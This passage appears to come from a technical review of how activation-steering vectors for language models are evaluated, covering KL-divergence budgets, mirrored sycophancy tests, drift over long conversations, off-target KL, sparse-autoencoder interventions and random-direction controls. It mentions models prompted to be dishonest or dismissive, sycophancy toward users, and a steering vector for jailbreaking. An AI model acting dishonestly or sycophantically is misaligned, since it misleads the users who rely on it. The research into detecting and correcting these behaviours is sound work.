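Conditions can also turn steering on where it isn't needed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to restore honesty and compassion in models whose system prompts told them to be dishonest or dismissive. One of their methods moves a token's activation to a fixed point on the honest side of a linear classifier's boundary, unless the activation is already on that side. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, activations from ordinary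 benchmark prompts fell close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method steered many of them too and reduced the model's capabilities. Measuring KL on ordinary prompts would probably have revealed this problem.

### Harm within the target task

Neutral prompts can't show whether the behaviour changed in the right way. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong, but a vector that made the model disagree with everyone would also pass a test in which every user is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore added cases to their test in which the user is right.

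One experiment used 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with two prompts for each fact. The user asserts something false in one prompt and is correct in the other. The models were a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The steering vectors came from earlier experiments, and every direction met the usual KL budget on neutral prompts. Each model answered the 128 prompts without steering, with the vector, with its exact opposite, and with 960 comparison directions.

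Luo and colleagues scored two models in two ways, giving four results. The choice score compares complete answer options, and the continuation score compares a correct continuation with an incorrect one, adjusted for length. To pass, the vector had to raise the score when the user was wrong without lowering it by more than 0.10 when the user was right, judged by 99 per cent lower confidence bounds.

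All four scores rose when the user was wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that a paper on such a vector would naturally report this result. When the user was right, only Qwen's choice score held up. Qwen's continuation score fell by 0.13, and DeepSeek's two scores fell by 0.29 and 0.13.

A little algebra shows why this looks like general opposition to the user. Suppose a vector adds t to a score by favouring the truth and o by favouring disagreement with the user. When the user is wrong, the truth and disagreement point to the same answer, so

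change with a wrong user = t + o

When the user is right, they point to different answers:

change with a correct user = t − o

A vector that only made the model more truthful would raise both scores. If the score falls for correct users, o must be larger than t. This happened in three of the four results, a pattern Luo and colleagues call "consistent with generic opposition to the user rather than factual correction". The mean difference could have picked up disagreement along with truthfulness, because in the construction pairs they describe, the desired response always begins with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes".

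Even the successful result is weaker than it appears. When the user was wrong, Qwen's choice score rose, but the number of questions it answered correctly fell from 51 to 50 out of 64. When the user was correct, that number stayed at 63. A score can move a long way without changing any answers. In a separate experiment with directions learned by training, the score shift grew from about 4 to 12 as strength increased, but only one setting changed at least 10 per cent of the answers, and its KL was 64.66 nats.

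Luo and colleagues also had three people rate the models' free-form answers. The table compares these ratings with the two scores. The last column gives the change in how often the model stated the correct fact.

| Model | Choice score | Continuation score | Human-rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Rose for wrong users, held for correct users | Rose for wrong users, fell for correct users | +1.6 points for wrong users, 0 for correct users |
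| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Rose for wrong users, fell for correct users | Rose for wrong users, fell for correct users | +17.2 points for wrong users, +3.1 for correct users |

In the ratings of written answers, DeepSeek corrected more false claims and did no worse with users who were right, although its scores had suggested that it was merely contrary. Qwen, which had the only passing score, hardly changed. The evidence for general opposition therefore comes from the models' preferences between prepared answers, and DeepSeek's written answers did not show it. The written test could have missed some corrections, because it cut every answer off at 64 tokens and nearly all answers reached that limit.

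### Drift over long outputs

Short tests are also poor at detecting damage that accumulates. Luo and colleagues measured KL over 16 tokens, and Siu and colleagues let models write 64 tokens in their generation tasks. In a conversation, a steered model's earlier replies become part of its input, so an odd phrase in one reply can make the same phrase more likely in the next.

Herbster and colleagues tested this by having a steered copy of a model talk to an unsteered copy playing the user. In each of 20 honesty scenarios, the user spent five turns questioning an assistant that was hiding several aspects of a mistake. In each of 40 compassion conversations, a distressed user sought support for ten turns. The researchers had chosen all steering strengths based on single replies.

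The two measures of repetition were the number of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, so unsteered conversations served as a baseline. Adding the same vector at every token caused the most repetition in both tests. A method that reflects only the misaligned activations across the classifier's boundary caused the least, and in the honesty test its repetition stayed close to the baseline.

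In the honesty test, coherence ratings stayed high for all three methods, because a reply can be fluent and still repeat the one before it. In the compassion test, coherence under constant steering declined over the ten turns, even though single replies at the same strength had passed the coherence requirement.

To help find drift over a conversation, a researcher can feed each steered reply to an unsteered copy of the model and calculate reverse KL turn by turn. A steady rise suggests that the steered history is making the output stranger, but it can also mean that the conversation has moved to a topic on which the vector has more effect.

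### When a high KL is harmless

An intended change can produce a very large KL. Suppose a vector switches a model from English to French. If steering raises the combined probability of French words at the next token from 0.001 to 0.9, the reverse KL is at least 5.9 nats, about 59 times a budget of 0.1. A change from formal to casual style is less extreme, but it also affects many tokens.

KL can also be a better guide to whether a vector has a useful effect for some behaviors than for others. In an experiment with about 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors (all at right angles to one another), plots of KL seemed to show where the vectors for writing code and for jailbreaking stopped having a meaningful effect. The plots did not show this for vectors that made the model talk about aliens or pose science problems, and the magnitude of those vectors was a better guide. This may be because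 code uses very different tokens from English prose, but that doesn't explain the jailbreak result, since jailbroken answers are also in English. The experiment measured KL only at the last token position, so small samples may account for some of the difference.

Park and colleagues separate wanted from unwanted change by measuring KL only on the off-target part of the distribution. They list pairs of tokens that differ in the steered concept, such as "father" and "mother" for gender, and merge each pair into a single entry, here "parent". Tokens without a partner, such as "friend", keep their own entries. KL between the merged distributions is the off-target KL. It ignores any shift from "father" to "mother" but includes any shift from either of them to "friend". The total splits exactly:

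KL(p ‖ q) = off-target KL + Σ p(pair) · KL(within the pair)

with the sum running over all pairs. Unlike the answer-excluded KL that Zhang and colleagues used, off-target KL registers probability that leaks from the paired tokens to the others.

The usual method, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, can cause this leak. Suppose the model continues a sentence with "father" at probability 0.64, "mother" at 0.01 and "friend" at 0.35. The vector raises the logit of "mother" and lowers that of "father" by the same amount. The table shows the results for shifts of 2.08, which makes the two words equally likely, and 4.16, which swaps their probabilities. It also shows an alternative, dual steering, when the two words are equally likely.

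| Steering | father | mother | friend | Total KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.010 | 0.350 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean, shift of 2.08 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.686 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Dual, "father" and "mother" equal | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Euclidean, shift of 4.16 | 0.010 | 0.640 | 0.350 | 2.62 | 0 |

Halfway through the swap from "father" to "mother", Euclidean steering has almost doubled the probability of "friend", a word unrelated to the concept. The logit of "friend" did not change, but lowering the logit of "father" removed far more weight from the softmax total than "mother" gained. The complete swap has four times the total KL of the halfway point but no off-target KL. Total KL would therefore rank these two strengths in the wrong order for a researcher who cares about side effects.

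If the hidden state is the vector of logits, dual steering adds the vector to the probabilities instead, moving 0.315 from "father" to "mother" and leaving "friend" alone. In a real model it works on the average output vector. Each token y has a vector γ_y, which the model multiplies by the final hidden state h to get that token's logit. The average is

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) γ_y

Euclidean steering adds a multiple of the concept direction β to h. Dual steering looks for a new hidden state h′ with

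φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ

where t sets how far to go. Park and colleagues prove that, among all hidden states with a given score on a linear classifier for the concept, the one with the lowest forward KL from the original satisfies this equation. If the classifier fully determines the probability of the concept, and the concept has the same probability within every pair, the same hidden state also has the lowest off-target KL.

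In practice, the method takes many small steps. Each step solves FΔh = εβ, where F is the local Fisher matrix at the final layer and ε is small. Wang and colleagues derived the same multiplication by the inverse of F for a single small step, but dual steering recalculates F as the distribution changes. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, F is almost zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution, so Park and colleagues add a small constant to F's diagonal. With that constant added, steering first spreads probability over more tokens, which makes the concept easier to change.

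The comparison of dual and Euclidean steering used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with captions. The language tests changed the form of verbs or switched from English to French, using more than 300 token pairs. When both methods gave the target concept the same probability, dual steering generally had lower off-target KL, lost less probability from the pairs and changed the ranking of other tokens less. Euclidean steering leaked most at intermediate strengths, as in the table.

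The advantage depends on how the researcher builds the direction. Most steering vectors are the difference between mean hidden states. With these, Euclidean steering also kept off-target KL low for several concepts, though it still reordered the other tokens. The tests cover only the final layer, whereas most steering is applied at earlier layers. Measuring off-target KL also requires a list of clear token pairs for the concept, which is easy to write for verb endings but doesn't exist for honesty or sycophancy.

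### Cross-entropy, coherence and capability

The checks in common use besides KL each have their own blind spots. One is the cross-entropy of steered text under the unsteered model, which is the average negative log-probability that the unsteered model gives to each token the steered model wrote. It needs no access to the steered model's probabilities. If both models see the same prompt, then on average

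cross-entropy = reverse KL + entropy of the steered distribution

In the three-token example from the start, the unsteered distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the steered one is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cross-entropy of steered text under the unsteered model is 1.12 nats, the sum of 0.09 nats of reverse KL and 1.03 nats of entropy. If the steered model collapsed and wrote only token A, the cross-entropy would fall to 0.36 nats. Text from the unsteered model has a cross-entropy of 0.80 nats, so by this measure the broken model would look more natural than the original. Repetitive loops can therefore pass a cross-entropy check, so the check needs to be paired with a repetition count.

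Herbster and colleagues made good use of cross-entropy by choosing a different reference. They steered a model that had a malicious system prompt, then scored its answers with an unsteered model that had a benign system prompt. In the compassion test, cross-entropy was lowest at the strengths they had selected by other means. KL from the unsteered model with the malicious prompt would have been lowest at zero strength, where the model was still dismissive. If a prompt can produce the desired behaviour, the unsteered model with that prompt is a better reference than the unsteered model with its original prompt.

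Coherence ratings measure whether text is fluent and grammatical, so they can miss wrong answers. Herbster and colleagues had a language model rate coherence from 0 to 100, and only considered strengths that kept at least 90 per cent of the well-behaved model's coherence. At the strengths they chose, adding a constant vector still lowered scores on all three of their capability tests: MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which rate open-ended answers. In Luo and colleagues' study, human raters found 1,367 of 1,368 responses coherent, so coherence could not have distinguished a truthful vector from a contrary one.

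Automatic raters need checking too. Luo and colleagues compared labels from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with those of their human raters. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. They had required 0.80 in advance, so they treated the model's 246,528 labels as exploratory. Agreement may be higher with other models or simpler questions, but checking a rater against a few hundred human labels takes little effort.

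For summaries, a researcher can compare the output with a reference text. Braun and colleagues measured the overlap of words and meaning with human-written summaries, along with perplexity and the variety of word pairs. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering for sentiment left the overlap stable at coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. Steering for toxicity substantially reduced the overlap at coefficients above 1, but did not increase toxicity until the coefficient reached 2. The variety of word pairs was the most sensitive measure at moderate strengths. Overlap scores may barely change when a summary contains one invented sentence, so it is worth checking the summary's claims against the article too, particularly when steering for properties such as sentiment, which led to more invention than steering for readability did.

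Side effects between behaviours can go in only one direction. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering for toxicity also made summaries more negative, but steering for sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. Testing one vector's effect on the other behaviour therefore does not show whether the reverse effect exists.

### An order of checks after calibration

The cheapest checks come first, and all of them use the calibrated strength c without further adjustment.

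1. Measure forward and reverse KL on fresh neutral prompts, using several thousand if rare failures matter, and read the outputs with the highest values.
2. Measure KL separately on other kinds of text that users will send, such as code or other languages. For conditional steering, include prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate it.
3. Where the concept has clear token pairs, measure off-target KL on task prompts.
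4. Test the behaviour on mirrored cases in which the right response is the opposite, such as users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Score written answers as well as probabilities.
5. Generate responses of realistic length and conversations of several turns. Compare their repetition, coherence and factual accuracy with those of the unsteered model.
6. Run capability benchmarks and tests of unrelated behaviours, including social ones such as sycophancy.
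7. If a check fails, lower the strength and repeat the checks on new prompts. A prompt that asks for the behaviour may make up for the lost effect. For sentiment in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, Braun and colleagues got about the same shift from a coefficient of 0.5 with such a prompt as from 1.5 without it.

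## Comparing directions at one layer: equal length against equal KL

Researchers compare steering vectors at the same layer to find the better one or to test a vector against random directions. The small-step formula suggests that such comparisons are fairer at equal KL than at equal length, but few studies report both comparisons for the same interventions. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing interventions built from sparse autoencoder features.

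### Interventions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every direction a coefficient, and almost all the coefficients are zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results. Researchers call the directions features and the list of coefficients a code.

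The code depends on the encoding method as well as the dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the encoder is fast because it applies one fixed function to every activation, but this only approximates the best sparse code. A slower method can find different coefficients that reconstruct the activation at least as well.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an experiment's result depends on the researcher's choice of code. They moved grammatical information from one sentence, the donor, to another, the recipient. A recipient might begin "The dog near the trees", which a model should continue with "is", while its donor begins "The dogs near the trees" and needs "are". For a fixed group of 6 or 12 features, they subtracted the recipient's coefficients from the donor's and decoded the difference into one vector for each token position. They added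 these vectors to the recipient's activations and measured how far the logit margin between "is" and "are" moved towards the donor's answer. They counted an answer switch if the donor's answer ended up with the higher logit.

The reference intervention used the encoder's own codes. The alternatives used refitted codes, which keep the same active features but choose the coefficients that reconstruct the activation most closely. The gap is the absolute difference between an alternative's effect and the reference's effect on the same input. If the reference moves the margin by 5.0 logits and the refit moves it by 4.8, the gap is 0.2 logits. A small gap means only that the two codes have similar effects, not that either is correct.

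Before measuring the gap, they rescaled each refit to match the reference in one of four ways:

- equal total length, with one multiplier for all positions in an input;
- equal length at each position, with a separate multiplier for each;
- equal KL, with one multiplier that gives the same forward KL for the next token on that input;
- equal answer-excluded KL, which ignores the two answer tokens.

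### Results on new sentences

The main test of refits used 304 new inputs and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues fixed the sentences and the analysis in advance, but they chose this model and feature group after seeing earlier results. The reference switched 175 of the 304 answers.

| Rescaling of the refit | Mean gap (logits) | Switches lost | Switches gained |
|---|---|---|---|
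| None | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Equal length at each position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal KL | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal answer-excluded KL | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

Matching by KL left a gap about one ninth as large as matching by total length did, a difference of 0.160 logits (95 per cent confidence interval 0.131 to 0.191). Refit and reference disagreed about the switch on 12 inputs without rescaling, and still on 12 with each kind of length matching. The unscaled refits were mostly too strong, and the length-matched ones were mostly too weak.

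In one of the lost switches, which involved a schoolgirl and an iceberg, the unsteered model scored "is" 4.92 logits above "are". The reference put "are" ahead by 0.23. The refit left "is" ahead by 0.03 at equal total length, but put "are" ahead by 0.21 at equal KL.

Equal KL also gave a smaller mean gap than equal total length in all five earlier sets of inputs, which covered two Gemma models and the same Llama (0.008 to 0.041 logits, against 0.033 to 0.160). Both gaps were small compared with the 3 to 5 logits by which the reference typically moved the margin in these sets, so the choice of rescaling mattered mainly for inputs where the final margin between the two answers was close to zero. Even for those inputs, a smaller mean gap did not guarantee fewer lost switches, since each method lost one in the set from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

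### The exception

Matching length at each position did better on a small set of sentences about gender, in which a cue such as "male" or "female" determines whether the model continues with "himself" or "herself". On the 24 inputs that every method could match, the mean gap was 0.012 logits at equal length per position, 0.047 at equal KL and 0.085 at equal total length. The set was too small for a confidence interval, and another 18 inputs were excluded because they failed the matching requirements at one or more positions.

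This result probably arose because the refits pointed in almost the same direction as the reference (their mean cosine was about 0.998, where 1 means the same direction) but differed in how they spread their length over the token positions. Equalising the length at each position therefore made a refit nearly identical to the reference, with nearly identical effects. A single multiplier chosen by KL scales every position by the same factor, so it cannot remove this difference.

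The result supports matching length by position when two interventions are nearly parallel. It provides little evidence about vectors that point in different directions, which most comparisons of steering vectors involve.

### Vectors that point in different directions

A second group of alternatives tests that case. Zhang and colleagues constructed codes that reconstruct the activations as well as the encoder's codes do, but whose vectors point as far from the reference as their optimiser could get them. They also required these vectors to have the same length as the reference at every position. The unscaled candidates are therefore already norm-matched, so comparing them before and after KL matching compares equal length with equal KL.

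In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the candidates had a median cosine of 0.83 with the reference. KL matching succeeded on 478 of 504 inputs. On those inputs, the mean gap was 0.752 logits at equal length and 0.028 at equal KL, and disagreements about whether the answer switched fell from 77 to 8. The estimated reduction in the gap, 0.724 logits, has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 0.32 to 1.12, but it is far from zero. In an earlier, more extreme example with 24 inputs, the reference switched ten answers, while the candidate switched only one at equal length and all ten at equal KL.

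The geometry suggests why KL matching worked. In a later test on the same model, the single multiplier that best equalised average KL was 1.25. Multiplying a vector with a cosine of 0.83 to the reference by 1.25 gives it a component along the reference direction of about 1.04 times the reference vector's length, roughly making up for the difference in direction. The perpendicular component seems to have changed the output little. If so, norm matching gave that component the same weight as the rest, although it had less effect.

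### Inputs that could not reach the target

Matching failed most often on inputs where the two interventions differed most. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the 26 unmatched inputs had a mean gap of 1.98 logits at equal length, compared with 0.75 for the matched inputs. When Zhang and colleagues included the unmatched inputs, using the closest match found for each, the mean gap after calibration rose from 0.028 to 0.076.

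KL matching succeeded less often in other settings. With the original multipliers of 0 to 2, it succeeded on 92 of 124 candidate inputs for one Llama dictionary, 75 of 106 for another, and only 16 of 40 for gender. A wider range tried later recovered many of the failed inputs, but the recovered inputs still disagreed more. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, their mean gap was 0.392 logits. They typically needed multipliers of 2.3 to 3, which made the added vectors more than twice as long as the reference and may have pushed the activations outside their usual range.

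A higher target also makes matching harder. Zhang and colleagues scaled the reference and the candidate to a series of targets, from a quarter to one and a half times the reference's own answer-excluded KL. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the number of matched inputs fell from 339 of 346 at the lowest target to 209 at the highest, though the mean gap among matched inputs stayed between 0.037 and 0.074 logits. Some individual gaps were much larger. On the 205 inputs that matched at every target, the gaps at the lowest target averaged 0.08 logits but reached 1.42.

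A study that reports only matched inputs would therefore overstate how well KL matching works.

### Is the comparison circular?

One objection to these results is that Zhang and colleagues measured KL on the same input and at the same token as the effect they were comparing. If the answers "is" and "are" hold nearly all the probability, KL is little more than another measure of the margin between them.

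Suppose the only possible next tokens are "is", with probability 0.9, and "are", with probability 0.1. A vector that makes them equally likely produces a forward KL of 0.37 nats. Any other vector that raises the probability of "are" and produces the same KL must also make them equally likely. The gap between two such vectors would be zero however different they were, so equal KL would do better than equal length by definition.

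Answer-excluded KL partly addresses the circularity. On the 304 new Llama inputs, it left a gap of 0.029 logits, compared with 0.021 under full KL and 0.181 under equal total length, and it lost two switches. Direct use of the answer probabilities therefore explains only a small part of KL's advantage over equal length. Some circularity may remain, because "was" and "were" probably shift along with "is" and "are". Zhang and colleagues also added this comparison after seeing the main results.

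For gender, matching on answer-excluded KL made agreement worse than not rescaling. All 40 inputs reached the target, but the refits' mean gap rose from 0.089 logits without rescaling to 0.139, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase (0.008 to 0.091) excludes zero. Splitting the full KL into its parts shows that matching brought the refit closer to the reference on the rest of the vocabulary but moved it further away on the balance between "himself" and "herself". The two parts needed different multipliers, and matching on answer-excluded KL gave the one that suited the rest of the vocabulary.

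A smaller experiment shows that interventions with equal KL on an input can have different effects. Zhang and colleagues took six random features and weakened the agreement features until both groups produced the same KL, about 0.0011 nats. The agreement features moved the margin by 0.730 logits and the random ones by 0.098. The agreement features had the larger effect on 24 of the 25 inputs where the KLs matched. Neither group switched any answers at such a low KL, and the KLs did not match on another nine inputs, so the experiment covers only very weak interventions. But it does show that KL can come mostly from tokens unrelated to the behaviour.

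The degree of circularity thus depends on how much of the probability the answers hold. A researcher who matches KL on the evaluated input should report that share, along with the result with the answers excluded.

### One strength for all inputs

Matching each input separately also uses information that is not normally available when steering a model. Someone who steers a chatbot picks one strength and applies it to every request. Zhang and colleagues approximated this by choosing a single multiplier for the candidates on some inputs and testing it on others. The table compares the mean gaps on the test inputs.

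| Model | Equal length | One shared multiplier, by mean KL | Separate multiplier for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters (346 inputs) | 0.876 | 0.704 | 0.046 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters (64 inputs) | 0.561 | 0.313 | 0.015 |

In the larger model, the shared multiplier closed a fifth of the gap, while separate multipliers closed 95 per cent. The shared multiplier also increased the gap on 216 of the 346 inputs. In the smaller model, it closed 44 per cent of the gap and increased the gap on 24 of 64 inputs.

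In the larger model, the shared multiplier matched the average KL as intended, with the candidates' mean on the test inputs at 0.0969 nats against 0.0981 for the reference. But individual inputs needed different multipliers. Most of those that got worse had needed less than the shared value of 1.25 and were already close to the reference at equal length. Even the best shared multiplier on the grid, 1.5, chosen with full knowledge of the effects, left a mean gap of 0.571 and made 233 inputs worse.

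Equal average KL was therefore a fairer basis than equal length in these two models, but its advantage was much smaller than the main results suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe matching by input as a diagnostic. Researchers can use it to check whether two interventions still differ once their outputs have moved equally far, but not to predict how they will compare at a fixed strength.

All of this evidence comes from short sentence beginnings and two kinds of grammatical agreement. Zhang and colleagues tried to add five more phenomena, including pronoun case, but each failed an earlier requirement, such as accurate reconstruction by the autoencoder. The interventions also change with every input, unlike ordinary steering vectors.

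### 960 directions at equal KL

Luo and colleagues avoided the circularity by measuring KL and behaviour on separate texts. They compared an anti-sycophancy mean-difference vector with 960 other directions at layer 28 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They set every direction to their usual KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts.

The 960 directions came from three families of 320. The first contained random directions, with all orientations equally likely. The second contained random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the steering vector from its own data after reversing randomly chosen contrast pairs, so that the two sides of a pair were no longer labeled consistently.

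The table gives the average change in the sycophancy-resistance score for the steering vector and for the other 846 directions, which are sorted into nine groups by their cosine with the steering vector.

| Cosine with the steering vector | Directions | Mean change in score | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | +1.09 | 26% |
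| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | +2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | +3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | +3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | +3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | +4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the steering vector) | 1 | +4.23 | 100% |

The random directions averaged 26.5 per cent of the steering vector's effect. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the steering vector averaged more than 40 percentage points higher, and the steering vector itself added only another 27. These are averages over different kinds of direction, from one behaviour at one layer of one model. Luo and colleagues measured the cosines afterwards instead of assigning them, so the table shows only an association.

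### What random controls can show

To show that a steering vector carries a particular concept, researchers usually compare it with random directions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal to any given vector. Here their cosines with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014. The control therefore tests the vector only against directions that have almost nothing in common with it.

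None of the 320 random directions matched the effect of Luo and colleagues' vector. But a much worse vector would also have done well on this test, since the average direction at a cosine of 0.30 scored 3.07, above the random effects' 95th percentile of 2.35. Beating random directions is evidence that a vector's orientation matters, but not that the researcher has found the right orientation or even one close to it.

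Random directions also have an effect. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, random directions at the same KL produced, on average, a quarter of the vector's effect. A comparison with only the unsteered model would have credited that quarter to the vector. One random direction is not enough to estimate this baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction, which reduced a measure of social events in generated stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Another random direction could have had a smaller effect or the opposite one. The study's real direction still stood out clearly, but a weaker direction might not have.

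The family with reversed pairs was a harder test. Four of its 320 directions had a larger effect than the steering vector, and their cosines with it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. A quarter of the family had cosines above 0.5, which is surprising at first because reversing pairs at random should cancel whatever the labels have in common.

The cancellation makes the vector shorter but need not turn it. Suppose every contrast pair differs along the same line. Any sum of these differences, with any mixture of plus and minus signs, still lies on that line. Reversing half the pairs would produce a very short vector, and rescaling it to the KL budget would turn it back into the steering vector or its opposite. Norm matching would do the same. In real data the differences only partly share a line, and Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for how far the reversed vectors stay aligned:

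standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

Here dᵢ is the difference between the activations for pair i, and u is the steering vector scaled to length one. The right-hand side measures how much of a typical difference lies along the steering vector. It was 0.61 in this case, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data would not remove the overlap. In simulations with three datasets and seven layers each, all from Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

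Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines between the controls and the steering vector. This requires no extra model runs and lets readers see which alternatives the vector has outperformed.

### Why partly aligned directions do so well

KL matching itself may explain part of the flat curve in the table. Imagine a direction with cosine t to the steering vector, whose remaining part is at right angles and has no effect on the behaviour. At equal length its effect is simply t times that of the steering vector, to first order. At equal KL, the remaining part matters only to the extent that it causes KL. If one unit of the steering vector causes r times as much KL as one unit of the remaining part, and the two parts shift the logits independently, the small-step formula gives

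share of the effect = t√r / √(t²r + 1 − t²)

For t = 0.30, the share is 30 per cent if r is 1, but 71 per cent if r is 10. The search for the right strength lengthens the vector until its useful part produces most of the effect, while the inert part adds little KL divergence.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues fits this account. They built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score and scaled each to the same KL budget. As the cosine rose tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, the effect rose only from 1.70 to 4.27. At equal length, the first-order effect would have risen tenfold. The formula reproduces the effects at all seven cosines they tested to within 0.08, using the random directions' average of 1.12 as a baseline, r = 50 and a maximum additional effect of 3.9. Because r and the maximum were fitted to the same seven points, this agreement shows only that the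 formula is plausible.

The steering vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient, but at equal KL it did about as well as the best of the constructed directions.

Comparing vectors at equal length penalises a vector for every component that does not help the behaviour, while comparing them at equal KL penalises it only for components that change the output on the neutral prompts. Researchers usually care about those changes when steering. But equal KL also makes a rough estimate of a direction look almost as good as an accurate one, so it is a poor way to show that a direction is accurate.

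Luo and colleagues argue for KL matching from the small-step formula. They report no results for the same 960 directions at equal length, so we can't tell from their data whether norm matching would have changed any of their conclusions. Raj ran both kinds of control on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The real vectors substantially outperformed both random directions of the same length and directions matched by off-target KL. The kind of matching may not change the conclusion for vectors with a clear effect. It is more likely to matter when two competing vectors perform similarly or when a vector barely beats its controls.

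### Rankings at several budgets

Kaneko and colleagues used KL matching to rank whole methods. They proposed a way to train sparse features so that the features at one layer predict those at the next, and compared it with seven existing methods. They steered eight small models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers.

At the main budget of 0.05 nats per token, the new method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 Large, for example, it shifted the average probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, against 0.178 for the best other method. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where another method produced a shift of 0.158, against 0.152 for the new method. The ranking was the same at budgets of 0.01 and 0.10 nats.

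This stability makes the ranking easier to use, but the small-step formula also predicts it. As long as each method's effect grows with the square root of KL, changing the budget multiplies all the effects by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The tenfold range of budgets corresponds to only about a threefold range of strengths. The result suggests that the methods' curves do not cross within this range, though they might cross outside it.

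Kaneko and colleagues also do not compare results at equal KL with results at equal vector length. They report no ranking at equal length, and it isn't obvious how they would define one, since they steer every layer at once.

The paper reports that steering improved GPT-2 Large's accuracy by 0.498 on a truthfulness test with 163 questions, but it does not state the unit. If this is a fraction, steering produced about 81 more correct answers while moving the next-token distribution by only 0.05 nats per token. If it is in percentage points, the improvement is less than one question on average. Under either reading, the sentiment results are a safer basis for the ranking.

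### Deciding what to hold equal

The right kind of matching depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Question | Hold equal | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which vector changes the behaviour most for a given side effect? | KL on neutral prompts | Target effect |
| Which vector reaches a required level of behaviour with the least side effect? | Target effect | KL on neutral prompts, and other checks for damage |
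| Do two interventions still differ once they move the output equally far? | KL on each evaluated input, with and without the answer tokens | Target effect |
| Which directions is the model most sensitive to? | Length | KL |
| Do two nearly parallel interventions differ only in how they spread over positions? | Length at each position | Target effect |
| Is a vector better than an arbitrary push? | KL on neutral prompts, for several hundred random directions | Target effect |
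| Is a vector an accurate estimate of a concept's direction? | Neither is enough | Cosines with vectors built from independent data |

Someone choosing a vector will usually face one of the first two questions. The two can have different answers, because the vector that does best at 0.01 nats may be unable to produce the required level of behaviour without making the text incoherent. Park and colleagues addressed the second question when they compared dual and Euclidean steering at equal probability of the target concept.

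Length remains the right quantity to hold equal when KL is the outcome of interest, as in a study of which directions a model responds to. Matching KL would remove the differences such a study is trying to measure. Length is also worth reporting after KL matching. If one vector needs five times the length of another to reach the same KL, most of it may have no effect on the output, or it may be pushing the activations far outside their normal range. Neither problem can be detected from KL alone.

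## Comparing layers and models

Activations at a single layer have much the same length whichever steering vector a researcher tests. That length can differ by large factors between layers, and even more between models, so a strength that works for one layer or model may be useless or destructive in another.

### How activation length varies

The residual stream tends to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the total. If 32 layers each added a vector of the same length at right angles to the others, the total would be about 5.7 times as long as one vector. In practice, later layers often add longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) have lengths of about 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. The total can also grow abruptly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of sparse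 autoencoder features, reports an activation length of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24.

Lengths differ even more between model families. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured them at 44 per cent of each model's depth and found about 10 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 40 in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen and 40,000 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

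A steering vector of fixed length can be too large at one layer and too small at another. In a survey of Qwen3-8B's layers, vectors at a fixed scale of 10 produced incoherent text when added at early layers and had weak effects when added at late ones.

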